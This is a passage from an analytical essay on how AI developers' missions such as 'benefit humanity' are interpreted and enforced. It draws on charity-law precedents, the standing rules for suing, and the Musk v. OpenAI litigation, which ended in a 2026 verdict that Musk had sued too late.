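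In the same month, Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally, arguing that less careful rivals would carry on anyway. It kept its limits with the Pentagon, although a rival was equally ready to take that business. The two decisions can be reconciled, because a pause might have made Anthropic lose its place among the leading developers, while keeping the limits put a smaller part of its business at risk. A company can also decline to do something itself even if it cannot stop others from doing it. But Anthropic's leaders drew the distinction between the two cases themselves, without a basis for it in the certificate.

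Anthropic kept to the decision through weeks of pressure, so Amodei had effective authority over his own company, though none over the government. An abstract published by LexBlog treats the confrontation as a stress test of public benefit corporation law. It concludes that even stricter rules for such companies would not protect a mission from a state whose power to compel exceeds any private company's ability to resist.

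### Resignations, briefs and letters

Employees more often leave one at a time than threaten to leave all at once, and individual departures put less pressure on the company. The most consequential departures from OpenAI were those of the people who later founded Anthropic. Fried and Reiter note that after the 2023 crisis, the researchers who seemed most concerned with safety also left, and some started potential competitors. People who resign can pursue their view of the mission elsewhere, but fewer people remain to argue for it at the company they left.

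Equity can also keep former employees quiet. Until May 2024, people leaving OpenAI had to promise not to criticize the company or risk losing equity they had already earned. OpenAI abandoned the practice after it became publicly known.

In April 2025 twelve former employees offered a brief to the court hearing Musk's lawsuit. They wrote that OpenAI had used the Charter and the nonprofit's control to recruit and keep staff, and that they themselves had taken both as serious commitments. If so, the Charter was partly a promise to employees, some of whom could have earned more elsewhere. The brief is good evidence of what those twelve understood but not of what most employees thought, and its signers had chosen to oppose the company's plans.

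That same month, more than 30 people, including nine former employees, asked the attorneys general of California and Delaware to stop OpenAI's restructuring, Fortune reported. OpenAI dropped its plan a few weeks later. Unlike the former employees, the attorneys general had the power to obstruct the plan, so the letters probably mattered mostly because they gave officials information and arguments.

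Former employees who worked under the same Charter can also disagree about what the mission requires. Rosie Campbell, who used to work at OpenAI, testified at the 2026 trial that developing commercial AI products took large amounts of computing power, but that this power was "not necessarily needed to achieve the mission" (The Mendocino Voice, 2026). Sutskever told the same court that without funding "there is no big computer".

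In 2018, thousands of Google employees signed a letter objecting to Project Maven, a Pentagon contract for analyzing drone footage. In response, Google let the contract lapse and published principles that ruled out AI for weapons. But its executives wrote those principles, and in 2025 they removed the promise about weapons.

On July 28, 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", asking the US government to back an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signers came from competing companies and addressed a government, which suited their aim. OpenAI's employees could threaten to leave in 2023 because Microsoft offered them what they wanted, a company with Altman in it. But someone who wants the whole industry to slow down gains nothing by moving to a rival. Executives and officials may have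 learned from the letter what many employees thought, but the signers did not threaten a mass departure, and no company had to act on the letter.

### Comparing conduct under three structures

If employees, suppliers and investors all push toward profit, different legal structures might produce similar behavior. Lévesque reaches that conclusion in a November 2026 study for the AI Now Institute, a research organization. Lévesque compares the legal structures of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic, including how OpenAI's changed over time, and then compares those structures with what the companies did. Lévesque finds that all three resolve "any tensions in favor of financial interest".

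Anthropic faces financial pressure. Its filing, which Lévesque cites, shows an operating loss of $1.26 billion on revenue of $33.2 billion in the first nine months of 2026. *Coming Soon* (2026), the announcement of the study, predicts that public listings will weaken the incentive to put the mission first, but adds that they also create new opportunities for shareholder activism.

The word "any" is too strong. Anthropic's refusal to the Pentagon put revenue at risk, and OpenAI held back a model in September 2026 after its researchers raised concerns. Either decision might later have attracted customers or staff, but if that possibility makes every costly decision an investment, no conduct could disprove the finding.

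Three companies are also too few to isolate the effect of a legal structure. In ECGI's *Aligned Structuring of AI Startups*, the legal scholar Gad Weiss declines to generalize from OpenAI and Anthropic for that reason, and doubts that enough information about them is public. Outsiders can see that a company released a model, but usually not whether a committee delayed it first or a director talked an executive out of a worse decision. Comparing OpenAI at different times doesn't isolate the effect either, because its size, products and rivals changed along with its structure.

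The AI Now Institute has a point of view, since it campaigns against the concentration of power in a few technology companies, but it takes no corporate funding and so has less reason than most to flatter them. A larger difficulty is that all three companies in Lévesque's study needed enormous amounts of capital and paid their staff partly in stock. If these financial pressures drive behavior, the study cannot show how a structure would perform in their absence. No leading AI developer has yet operated without them.

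## How courts treat vague purposes

Executives, employees and investors all have a stake in how a mission is interpreted, but judges usually don't. English and American judges have dealt with purposes as vague as "benefit humanity" for more than two centuries, mostly in disputes over wills and charities. In one of the best-known cases, the judges refused to uphold a trust because they thought its purpose was too vague.

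### The Bishop of Durham's trust

Ann Cracherode's 1801 will left the remainder of her fortune, about £30,000, to the Bishop of Durham to spend on whatever "objects of benevolence and liberality" he most approved of. After she died, her next of kin asked the Court of Chancery to declare the gift void and give them the money. The law report in vLex's *Morice v The Bishop of Durham* records that the bishop expressly disclaimed any personal interest. Sir William Grant, the first judge to hear the case, decided for the relatives in 1804, and Lord Eldon, the Lord Chancellor, agreed the following year.

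Their reasoning was roughly this:

1. A trustee must use property as the trust requires, so a court has to be able to control what the trustee does. In Grant's words, "an uncontrollable power of disposition would be ownership, and not trust".
2. Control means that the court can review the trustee's decisions, correct bad ones and carry out the trust itself if the trustee dies.
3. A court can do this only if it can tell which uses of the money the purpose allows, and if somebody has the right to ask for its help.
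4. "Benevolence and liberality" has no settled limits, covers more than the law counts as charity, and gives no particular person a claim.
5. No court could therefore control the bishop's spending, so the trust fails.
6. The will called the gift a trust, so the bishop cannot keep the money either, and it goes to the next of kin.

The fifth step needs more argument if control only means preventing abuse. A judge could have stopped the bishop from buying himself a racehorse, which is not benevolent on any reading. But Grant and Eldon also wanted a court to be able to run the trust. If the bishop had died, a judge might have had to choose between a struggling painter and a new bridge, with nothing in the will to guide the choice.

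### Why charities escape the rule

Grant accepted that a gift for charity does not fail in this way, however general its wording. If the giver has not settled the details, the Crown or the court can direct how to spend the money. The law could treat charity differently because the word had a legal definition. Parliament listed charitable uses in a statute of 1601, and judges later accepted other purposes that resembled them. Charities also had a public enforcer, the attorney general.

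The everyday word "charity" is hardly more exact than "benevolence", but two centuries of decisions about what counted as charity gave it a more precise legal meaning. In *The Independent Schools Council v The Charity Commission for England and Wales* (2011), the Upper Tribunal, a senior British court, explained that this technical meaning does not quite match the everyday one. In England and Wales, a charitable purpose must fit one of 13 descriptions in a statute and be for the public benefit. The tribunal added that ideas of public benefit change over time, so what counts as charitable can change too.

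### Which side "benefit humanity" falls on

By itself, "benefit humanity" looks more like the purpose of the bishop's trust than a charitable one. A company that sells a better refrigerator benefits humanity, but selling refrigerators is not charitable. A private trust with only this stated purpose would therefore risk failing under the traditional rule.

Lord Eldon suggested that a judge might uphold a gift with a vague purpose if the stated method makes that purpose definite enough. An earlier gift for distributing religious books included the happiness of mankind among its purposes. Eldon would have been inclined to uphold it because he took the giver to mean the kind of happiness that comes from religious and virtuous learning.

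OpenAI's nonprofit qualifies as a charity because its founders limited it to charitable and educational purposes. Its founding purpose, as a federal judge quoted it in an order published on FindLaw, also named a method: to "provide funding for research, development and distribution of technology related to artificial intelligence". The mission's vagueness is therefore unlikely to threaten the nonprofit's existence, though it still makes the directors' decisions hard to review.

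OpenAI Group and Anthropic are companies that own their property outright, so the rule about trusts does not apply to them. It would have applied to Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), which is not a charity and has a purpose almost as broad as the bishop's, but Delaware's statute keeps the trust valid by letting private parties enforce it. The statute does not define humanity's long-term benefit, so if a stockholder complained that the trustees had elected the wrong directors, the judge would face much the same difficulty as Grant and Eldon.

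### A hospital that wanted to run clinics

Queen of Angels Hospital was a charitable corporation in Los Angeles with close ties to an order of Franciscan nuns. In 1971 its board leased the hospital to a commercial operator for 25 years, at a rent that would soon reach at least $1 million a year. The board planned to spend much of the rent on free clinics for poor people in other parts of the city. California's attorney general objected, so the corporation asked a court to confirm that the lease was valid.

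*Queen of Angels Hospital v. Younger* (on FindLaw) concerned whether the corporation could give up its hospital and use the money for clinics. The trial judge decided that it could, but an appeals court reversed the decision in 1977. The board had relied on broad phrases in the articles of incorporation, such as medical treatment "of every kind" and "acts of Christian charity". The appeals judges agreed that these phrases covered clinics, but held that every other activity in the articles was listed on the assumption that the corporation would keep running a hospital.

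The judges also looked at how the corporation had behaved. It had run a hospital for 44 years, raised money from the public for one, and told the tax authorities that running a hospital was its business. The judges were willing to assume that clinics would be a desirable use of the money, but this did not change their decision. The board could keep the hospital, or close it and hand the assets to the charities its articles named as successors.

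Both sides agreed that an outpatient clinic is not a hospital, so the judges did not have to define either term. But they decided for themselves which of the corporation's purposes was essential, without deferring to the board.

The attorney general also challenged two payments. The nuns' order had claimed $16 million for its members' past work, and the board had settled by promising $200 a month for every sister over 70, including those who had never worked at the hospital. The judges rejected the settlement because the order had no reasonable basis for its claim. They allowed a fee for the hospital's lawyer, who had negotiated the lease while sitting on its board. They called his dual role "legal and professional dynamite", but he appeared to have followed the rules on disclosing it.

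If a California court applied this approach to OpenAI, it could use OpenAI's statements to donors and tax officials to help decide which parts of the organization's purpose are essential. Both sides might find support in those statements, since OpenAI has described its mission in six different ways. If the Foundation gave up AI and opened food banks, its position would be roughly the same as that of the hospital's board. But nothing in the mission is as easy to recognize as a hospital, so a court would have trouble finding that the directors had abandoned the mission while they still worked on AI.

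### How much a school must do for the poor

English charity law calls for a different kind of judgment when a charity clearly pursues its purpose but critics think it benefits too few people. In 2011 the Independent Schools Council represented about 980 fee-charging schools that were charities, and the average fee at its schools was £12,558 a year. The Charity Commission, which regulates charities in England and Wales, had issued guidance that a charity must not "unreasonably" restrict its benefits to people who could pay. The council asked the Upper Tribunal to strike out parts of that guidance.

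The tribunal had to decide how much a charitable school must do for people who cannot afford its fees, and who chooses how to do it. It held that a school whose constitution excluded the poor could not be a charity. A charitable school had to give the poor more than a token benefit. Above that minimum, its trustees could decide whether to offer scholarships, share teachers with state schools or do something else. "There will be no one right answer," the judges wrote. They held that the Charity Commission had been wrong to require a level of benefit it considered reasonable, and that a court should not impose its own view either.

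The trustees' policies still had to be rational, and a school with luxurious facilities could expect a stringent examination of how it benefited the public. Letting local residents use the school's swimming pool did not count as such a benefit, because it did not advance anyone's education.

The minimum was also hard to determine because it depended on each school's circumstances. The attorney general had asked about a series of hypothetical schools, and the judges declined to rule definitively on most of them. They said they regretted that they could not give trustees a clearer rule.

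The judges limited their reasoning to educational charities, so it is only a loose guide to OpenAI's Foundation. A court that followed it might require a charity for "all of humanity" to do something substantial for people who cannot pay for AI, and let the directors choose between free access, medical research and grants. This would not settle the release dispute, because the director who would release the model now and the one who would wait three months both expect the model to help large numbers of people, so both plans would be well above any minimum.

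### The charity member who had to vote yes

English judges usually refuse to tell trustees which reasonable choice to make. Lord Truro explained in 1851 that a court supervises the "honesty, integrity, and fairness" of trustees' deliberations but, except in particular cases, does not ask whether they reached the right conclusion. The UK Supreme Court made a striking exception in *Lehtimäki and others v Cooper* (2020).

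Christopher Hohn and Jamie Cooper founded a charity for children in developing countries, with assets of more than $4 billion. The charity became difficult to run when their marriage broke down. In 2015 they agreed that Cooper would leave and that the charity would give $360 million to her new charity. Company law required the charity's members, who had separate powers from its trustees, to approve the grant. Two of the three members, Hohn and Cooper, had conflicts of interest, which left the decision to the third, Marko Lehtimäki. He found it very hard to say whether the grant would be best for the children, partly because Cooper's new charity had such a short record.

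The trustees had already handed their own decision to the High Court. The judge accepted that a reasonable person could disagree with the grant, but he approved it and ordered Lehtimäki to vote for it. The Court of Appeal canceled that order because Lehtimäki intended to vote for whatever he honestly thought would serve the charity. The Supreme Court restored the order.

The Supreme Court's judges gave different reasons. Lord Briggs, joined by two others, held that Lehtimäki would have been free to oppose the grant if no court had ruled on it. But after a court had heard him and decided what was best for the charity, there was "no longer any legitimate debate". Lord Briggs said that voting against the grant would then breach his duty, and that he should resign if he could not follow the decision in good conscience. Lady Arden thought a member who honestly disagreed would breach no duty. She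 allowed the order as a rare exception because the founders' quarrel threatened the charity's survival. Lord Reed accepted the result but had doubts.

Lady Arden's reasoning is more convincing about what a duty is, because a court's ruling does not make an honest opinion disloyal. Lord Briggs's is more practical, because asking a court would be pointless if each body within a charity could keep acting on its own opinion after a final judgment.

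If Delaware's courts took the same approach, the directors of OpenAI's Foundation could ask a judge to settle a question they disagreed on, and the losing side would have to follow the decision. But the court could decide the case only because the trustees asked it to. The case also took five years from the agreement to the final judgment, while the model in the release dispute would be out of date after twelve months.

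### Princeton and the Robertson family

In 1961 Marie Robertson, an heiress to the A&P supermarket fortune, gave $35 million to support a graduate school of public affairs at Princeton University. The money went to a separate foundation. According to Princeton Alumni Weekly's *Robertson lawsuit settled*, the university chose four members of the foundation's board and the family chose three.

The foundation's grand aim, as quoted in The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Interpretations of Robertson Gift Agreement Differ* (2007), was to strengthen the US government and its ability to "defend and extend freedom throughout the world". Its fairly specific method was to support a school where people "may prepare themselves for careers in government service", with "particular emphasis" on international affairs.

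Marie's husband, Charles, led the board until shortly before he died in 1981. Princeton's president later said that such an arrangement works well while the donor can sit at the table and explain what he meant. In 2002 members of the family sued. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Judge Rules That High-Stakes Case Against Princeton U. Can Proceed* (2007) reports that they first objected to the choice of investment manager and later argued that Princeton had never been serious about training people for the federal government. An expert they hired identified $207 million of spending that he thought was unrelated to the mission. Princeton replied that it had built one of the country's most respected schools of public affairs and had charged the foundation $235 million less than it could have.

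Each side could find support in the text. The words "may prepare themselves" suggest that Princeton only had to offer good training, whatever jobs the students took afterwards. But "particular emphasis" suggests that a school whose graduates mostly went elsewhere had not fulfilled its purpose.

In preliminary rulings in October 2007, Judge Neil Shuster refused to hold the university's board members to the stricter standards of trust law. IU McKinney School of Law notes that he preferred the "more flexible and adaptable principles of corporate law". He would defer to the board members unless the family showed that they had breached their duties of care, loyalty and good faith. Princeton University's *Judge issues preliminary rulings in Robertson Foundation lawsuit* (2007), which gives the defendant's account, adds that without a conflict of interest the family would have to prove that the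 spending was completely outside the foundation's purposes. Shuster said the foundation could be separated from Princeton, but only in "the most egregious and nefarious of circumstances".

Princeton and the family settled in December 2008, before a trial. According to Princeton University's *Settlement retains Princeton's control, use of Robertson funds* (2008), the settlement dissolved the foundation and moved its assets, worth just over $900 million that June, into a fund that Princeton controls without the family. The fund has the same purpose as before, "as understood and interpreted by Princeton", so the university now has written authority to interpret it.

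The foundation also agreed to pay $40 million toward the family's legal costs and $50 million to a new charity that would prepare students for government service. The lawsuit therefore directed some money to the purpose the family said the gift was for, although no judge had adopted their reading. But the $90 million came out of the gift itself, and Princeton estimated that a trial and appeals would have cost each side more than $20 million on top of what it had already spent.

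### What judges leave to the board

The judges in these cases were willing to keep a charity within the outer limits of its purpose, to stop payments it had no good reason to make, and to check that its leaders had considered a decision honestly. They rarely chose between reasonable ways of serving that purpose, and in *Lehtimäki* they did so only after the trustees had asked them to. This pattern rests on a few disputes in England, California and New Jersey, one of which never reached a judgment, and none binds a Delaware judge. But the Delaware Supreme Court similarly declined to judge the wisdom of the Kirby foundation's directors.

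It is not always clear whether a judge is enforcing the limits of a charity's purpose or choosing between readings of it. The Los Angeles hospital board's reading of its articles was plausible enough to persuade the trial judge, but the appeals court rejected it. Judges seem more willing to decide what a charity's stated purpose means than how its board should carry it out.

The distinction between what a purpose means and how to carry it out could matter for OpenAI. A judge might decide whether "all of humanity" means every person or humanity as a whole, since that is a question about meaning. When to release a model looks more like a question about how to carry out the mission, but it also depends on what the mission means. If a judge ruled that "ensure" puts avoiding catastrophe ahead of saving lives on average, the directors could no longer justify an immediate release by the number of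 lives they expected it to save. Most judges would probably avoid such a ruling by treating the whole release dispute as a matter for the directors' judgment.

### Two ways to spend $100 million

Two hypothetical grants by the OpenAI Foundation illustrate the pattern. In one, the Foundation spends $100 million on a concert hall in San Francisco. In the other, it spends the same amount to give schools in poor countries access to OpenAI Group's models.

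| What a judge would probably ask | Concert hall | Models for schools |
|---|---|---|
| Does the mission allow it? | No, because it has nothing to do with AI | Yes, though other uses might do more good |
| Does an insider gain from it? | Only if, for example, a director owns the land | Possibly, because OpenAI Group receives the money |
| Did the directors consider it properly? | This could not save the grant | This could decide the case |

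Supporting music is a charitable purpose, but so was running free clinics in Los Angeles. A director might argue that a concert hall would attract AI researchers to the city. The Upper Tribunal considered a similar argument about schools opening their facilities to local people to improve the schools' reputation. It thought trustees could justify this if it cost little, but would struggle if it cost a lot and brought the school little in return. On that reasoning, $100 million would be far too much to spend on recruitment.

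The grant to schools is harder to challenge, even for someone sure the money should go to safety research, because a judge would not compare the two uses. But most of the Foundation's directors also sit on the board of the company that would receive the money, so a judge might look closely at the price and at who approved it. If the price was fair and the directors had considered other ways to help, the grant would probably stand.

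### Mission statements in securities and advertising law

Investors and customers might also claim that the company misled them about its mission. Under US securities law, an investor who sues for fraud has to show that the company made a false or misleading statement that would have mattered to a reasonable investor. Judges often dismiss broad statements about a company's values as "puffery", meaning praise so general that no sensible person would rely on it.

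Stockholders sued the bank Goldman Sachs over statements such as "our clients' interests always come first", which they said were false because the bank had hidden conflicts of interest. In 2021 the US Supreme Court told the lower courts to consider how generic these statements were when deciding whether they had affected the share price. Two years later an appeals court ruled that the stockholders could not sue as a class.

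Advertising law makes a similar distinction. When Pizza Hut sued Papa John's over the slogan "Better Ingredients. Better Pizza.", a federal appeals court held in 2000 that the slogan by itself was an opinion that nobody could prove true or false. A promise to benefit humanity is even harder to test than that slogan, and it describes an aim that a company can sincerely pursue and still fail to achieve.

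These judges had nothing definite to compare the company's conduct with, a problem Grant and Eldon would have recognized. Courts applying charity law can fill that gap with a long line of past decisions, but investors and customers have no comparable decisions about what benefits humanity.

A company can still be liable for more specific statements. If Anthropic told investors that it had tested a model for biological misuse when it had not, the vagueness of its mission would be no defense. The Supreme Court accepted in 2015 that even a statement of opinion can be false if the speaker does not believe it. An investor could therefore win by proving that a company's leaders never meant to put humanity first, but would need evidence such as an internal message admitting it.

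Companies have a legal reason to keep their public promises vague, because investors can check a specific promise and possibly sue over it. An AI developer takes on that risk if it promises to finish certain tests before every release, but not if it promises only to act responsibly.

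## Who may sue, and Musk v. OpenAI

A judge will interpret a company's mission only if someone has standing, the legal right to bring a particular complaint. An investor who loses money because of a false statement about safety tests can sue over it. But when a company neglects a mission to benefit humanity, the harm falls on humanity as a whole, which cannot sue. If nobody has standing, the board's interpretation prevails, even if it is a poor one.

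Courts limit standing partly to protect charities. If everyone who might benefit from AGI could sue OpenAI, any of its decisions could lead to thousands of lawsuits. But a narrow standing rule leaves enforcement to a handful of people, who may be too busy to sue or have no reason to.

### The possible plaintiffs

| Plaintiff | Whom they could sue | Main condition |
|---|---|---|
| Attorney general | The OpenAI Foundation | The charity must have enough connection with the state |
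| Serving director | The OpenAI Foundation, in California | Must still be in office |
| Donor | The OpenAI Foundation | Must have given for a specific purpose, in a state that lets donors sue |
| Person with a special interest | The OpenAI Foundation | Must have a stake that the general public lacks |
| Stockholder | The directors of OpenAI Group or Anthropic | Must own enough stock |

Until 1964, only the attorney general could enforce a charitable trust in California. That year, in *Holt v. College of Osteopathic Physicians and Surgeons*, the state's supreme court let a minority of a college's trustees sue to stop the majority from turning it into a conventional medical school. Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, the federal judge in California who heard Elon Musk's case against OpenAI, explained the decision in her January 2026 *Order Denying OpenAI Defendants' Motion for Summary Judgment*. The *Holt*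 court worried about relying on the attorney general alone and saw "no rule or policy against supplementing the Attorney General's power". It also thought trustees were unlikely to harass a charity with lawsuits, because there are few of them and they are responsible for running it.

Section 5142 of California's Corporations Code now lists who may sue over a breach of charitable trust, including the charity's directors and officers, the attorney general, and people with a contractual or property interest in the assets. Gonzalez Rogers held that the section applies to OpenAI, despite its incorporation in Delaware, because its assets and main activities are in California. If she is right, Kolter or Christiano, who sit only on the Foundation's board, could sue in California without the agreement of the other nine directors.

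Directors would probably have to sue before leaving the board. Musk and Shivon Zilis, who had both served on the nonprofit's board, also accused OpenAI's leaders of self-dealing, but Judge Gonzalez Rogers dismissed that claim because neither still had a position there. A director who resigns in protest may therefore give up the right to sue as well as a vote. Outsiders can ask the attorney general for permission to sue on the state's behalf. Musk and Zilis asked California's attorney general, who had not replied by March 2025.

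Donors have a weaker position because they have given their money away. American judges often follow the Restatements of Trusts, which summarize the law. The second, from 1959, said that the person who set up a charitable trust could not sue to enforce it, but the third says that this person can. In 2005 a California court let a donor sue the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA) for allegedly failing to fill an endowed chair in heart and chest surgery with a qualified person. That gift had unusually clear conditions, including which medical schools would get the money if UCLA did not meet them.

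Courts occasionally let other people sue if they have a special interest. Residents of a charitable nursing home might qualify if the charity planned to close it, since they are few and would lose their homes. A patient hoping for an AI-designed drug has the same interest as millions of others, so she would almost certainly not qualify.

### Stockholders and the 2% threshold

Stockholders in a PBC can sue its directors for failing to balance the required interests. Section 367 of Delaware's corporation statute requires the plaintiffs to own at least 2% of the shares between them. If the shares trade on a national stock exchange, the plaintiffs need 2% or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

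For a company worth $1 trillion, 2% is $20 billion. If the company is listed, $2 million in shares, or 0.0002% of its value, is enough to meet the threshold. At Anthropic's offering price of $83, that would be about 24,100 shares. OpenAI was preparing to list its shares at a valuation of up to $1 trillion, according to the University of Western Australia's *Elon Musk sued OpenAI and lost*. Until it does, only its largest stockholders could meet the threshold alone. It is unclear whether the threshold covers OpenAI's mission-only rule on safety and security, because that rule bars directors from balancing anything.

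The threshold for a listed company is low enough for a charity or a wealthy critic to meet. However, stockholders who sue on a company's behalf must generally have owned shares when the directors made the decision, so a critic could not wait for a bad release before buying shares. Most people who own $2 million of a company's stock also have little reason to sue to make the company less profitable.

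No court appears to have tried and decided a stockholder's claim that directors neglected a public benefit. Vice Chancellor Cook dismissed the case about MPower, the student lender, before trial, and the stockholders in that case sued over their own financial losses rather than a neglected public benefit.

### What Musk gave and what he was told

Musk sued OpenAI mainly as a donor. He co-founded the nonprofit in 2015, chaired it with Sam Altman, and gave it about $38 million. That total included quarterly payments of $5 million in 2016 and 2017, and $12.7 million for office rent. He kept paying the rent until September 2020, more than two years after he left the board.

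No document set out conditions for these gifts. Musk relied on emails, conversations and the nonprofit's founding papers, which say that the corporation is not for anyone's private gain and will "seek to open source technology for the public benefit when applicable". Open-sourcing a technology means publishing it so that anyone can use and modify it. The words "when applicable" mean that someone has to decide when the clause calls for publishing.

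In 2017 the founders began to doubt that donations could pay for AGI. Musk suggested attaching OpenAI to his car company, Tesla, while Altman, Greg Brockman and Ilya Sutskever appeared to prefer a for-profit affiliate. That September, Musk wrote that he would stop funding OpenAI until the others made "a firm commitment to stay" with it as a nonprofit. Altman replied that he remained "enthusiastic about the non-profit structure!"

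Brockman's private notes, which Musk's lawyers obtained, make these assurances look worse. In November 2017 he wrote that the founders could not say they were committed to the nonprofit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie". He also wrote that it would be wrong to "steal the non-profit" from Musk by converting it without him. The notes are good evidence that Brockman doubted what Musk was hearing, but weaker evidence of a promise, since people can change their minds about a structure they never promised to keep.

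### The injunction and the missing contract

In 2024, Musk filed and withdrew a case in California state court, then sued in federal court on August 5. By November he had added Microsoft as a defendant, and Zilis and his AI company, xAI, had joined him as plaintiffs. They made 26 claims, several about unfair competition. They also asked for a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that would have stopped OpenAI from converting to a for-profit while the case continued.

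At a hearing in February 2025, Gonzalez Rogers asked why Musk had given so much without a written contract. His lawyer said the relationship between Musk and Altman was built on trust. Fortune (2025) quotes her reply that it was "just a lot of money" to invest "on a handshake".

Judge Gonzalez Rogers refused Musk the injunction on March 4, in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Motion for a Preliminary Injunction* (2025). To get one, Musk had to show, among other things, that he would probably win at trial. She thought the emails were "highly suggestive" but called his chances of proving a charitable trust a "toss-up", partly because there was evidence that he had considered turning OpenAI into a for-profit himself.

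The rest of her reasoning on the trust helped Musk. If a trust existed, she wrote, the public would benefit from protecting it, and using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit would cause "significant and irreparable harm". She offered an early trial on the issue. But she noted that, soon after the hearing, Musk led a bid of about $97.4 billion for OpenAI's assets, which weakened his argument that the harm was irreparable.

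The ruling shows how hard it would be to get an injunction in a contested case such as the release dispute. An injunction is one of the few court orders that could come in time to delay a model, but courts usually deny one to a plaintiff who has only an even chance of winning. A vague mission makes it hard to show a better chance.

In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers dismissed Musk's claim that the emails formed an express contract, but let him argue that the parties' conduct implied one (The Volokh Conspiracy's *Elon Musk's Case Against OpenAI Can Go Forward, as to Some Claims* (2025)). That October, Musk dropped the implied contract claim and pursued unjust enrichment instead, the claim that OpenAI and its leaders had unfairly kept a benefit at his expense.

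### The ruling that sent the case to trial

OpenAI (2025) then asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the case without a trial. It argued that Musk had no standing and that there was no charitable trust for him to enforce. She rejected both arguments on January 15, 2026.

Gonzalez Rogers followed the third Restatement and held that Musk had standing to sue as the person who had set up the alleged trust. OpenAI objected that Musk had not given it the money directly, since much of it came through donor-advised funds, which are accounts at a charity. A donor to one gets an immediate tax deduction and gives up ownership of the money, but can still advise the charity where to send it. The judge held that using these accounts did not deprive Musk of standing, because otherwise only officials could enforce the conditions on a large share of charitable gifts.

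The judge relied on California law, but a federal trial judge cannot settle what that law is. California's supreme court could still decide that donors need a clearer stake, such as the conditions in the UCLA case.

Musk and OpenAI disputed whether the purpose of his gifts was specific enough to create a trust. A gift to a charity for its general purposes creates no trust, so the charity may spend it on anything within its mission. OpenAI said Musk's gifts were of this kind. Musk said he had given on the conditions that OpenAI remain a nonprofit and be open source. Gonzalez Rogers held that a condition can create a trust even if it matches what the charity already does. For example, a gift to a research hospital "to support medical research" can create a trust. She left the question of whether Musk had attached the conditions for trial.

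The claim that Microsoft aided a breach of trust also survived. In 2018 Microsoft's chief technology officer, Kevin Scott, wondered whether OpenAI's big donors knew of its commercial plans. He wrote that he could not imagine they had funded an open effort so that its staff could "build a closed, for profit thing on its back".

### Each side's case at trial

Musk dropped his fraud claims two days before the trial began on April 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left his claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment, and his claim against Microsoft. He wanted the court to remove Altman and Brockman and change OpenAI's structure, and said any damages should go to the nonprofit (Axios' *Elon gets his day in trial against OpenAI* (2026)). His expert attributed $134 billion of OpenAI's value to his donations.

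The two sides disagreed about whether the nonprofit form and open publication were part of the mission or only ways of pursuing it. Musk's lead lawyer, Steven Molo, compared OpenAI to a museum whose gift shop had taken over and sold the Picassos (Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026)). In his closing argument, Molo said the Foundation had hired employees only a month before the trial and now mostly made grants instead of doing AI research (Bloomberg Government's *Musk, Altman Make Final Pitches to Jury in Battle Over OpenAI*). He also pointed to private gain, including Brockman's stake of about $30 billion.

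OpenAI answered that it had spent Musk's money years ago, as he intended, and that no conditions on his gifts could last forever. Its lawyers also repeatedly mentioned the Foundation's stake in the company, worth about $200 billion, which made the Foundation one of the richest charities in the world. Microsoft said it had looked into OpenAI carefully before investing and had found no special conditions on Musk's gifts.

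The $200 billion is a good answer to the charge that OpenAI's leaders stole the charity's wealth, but a weaker one to the charge that they abandoned its purpose. The board of the Los Angeles hospital could have paid for many clinics with its rental income, but the appeals court still would not let it stop running a hospital. This argument was harder for Musk to make because OpenAI had not stopped working on AI. His own Tesla proposal also suggested he had once thought the mission could survive ties to a for-profit company.

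Several witnesses gave evidence on what the mission required, including Sutskever and Campbell, who disagreed over computing power. Jurors also saw Brockman's notes and heard hours of testimony about Altman's dismissal. Much of this evidence concerned the founders' honesty, which could help jurors decide whom to believe about a promise but not whether commercial products benefit humanity.

### What the judge told the jury

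The nine-person jury was advisory, so Gonzalez Rogers could have rejected its verdict, though she had indicated she would probably accept it. According to Piedmont Exedra's *Musk v. Altman week 3 analysis* (2026), she told the jurors that a charitable trust requires a gift for specific purposes, such as a gift to a hospital for research "on a particular disease, but not a gift to the hospital generally".

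This example is narrower than the one in her January ruling, where she accepted medical research in general as specific enough. Safe, open-source AI is more specific than a hospital's work as a whole but less specific than a particular disease, so the jurors could reasonably have decided either way. If Musk had given the money only "to benefit humanity", he would probably have had no case, because that is OpenAI's general purpose. Donors can therefore sue over particular promises that accompany a mission, but hardly ever over the mission itself.

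Before considering any of this, the jurors had to decide whether Musk had sued in time. Each claim had a statute of limitations, a legal deadline counted from when Musk knew, or should have known, that he could sue.

| Claim | Defendants | Time limit | Too late if Musk knew or should have known before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breach of charitable trust | Altman, Brockman and the Foundation | Three years | August 5, 2021 |
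| Unjust enrichment | The same three and OpenAI Group | Two years | August 5, 2022 |
| Aiding a breach of trust | Microsoft | Three years | November 14, 2021 |

The defendants had to argue that early events should have alerted Musk to a possible claim, while also insisting that they had done nothing wrong. They had many such events to cite. Musk testified before the trial that he began to suspect in 2017 that he was being "swindled". Altman sent him the proposed terms of the for-profit subsidiary in 2018 and a draft of its announcement in March 2019. In September 2020 Musk wrote publicly that OpenAI was "essentially captured by Microsoft".

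Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that Microsoft's first two investments, in 2019 and 2021, had not seemed to break any promise. Molo called the third, a $10 billion deal in January 2023, a "horse of a different color", because it gave Microsoft valuable rights to OpenAI's technology and more of the profits. On this account, Musk could not have sued over the real breach before January 2023.

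### The verdict and the appeal

On May 18, 2026, the jurors deliberated for less than two hours and unanimously found that Musk had sued too late. Gonzalez Rogers had started hearing evidence on remedies that morning, and Musk's damages expert had been testifying for an hour when the clerk announced that the jury had a verdict.

Chakraborty reports in *Jury Rejects Tech Trust Lawsuit Over Time Limits* that the jurors answered only two questions, one on the deadline for the charitable trust claim and one on the deadline for the unjust enrichment claim. Following the instructions on the form, they skipped everything else, including the claim against Microsoft and the defense that Musk had behaved unfairly. Gonzalez Rogers adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Neither she nor the jury decided whether Musk's gifts created a trust, whether OpenAI had to stay open source, or whether anyone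 had betrayed the mission.

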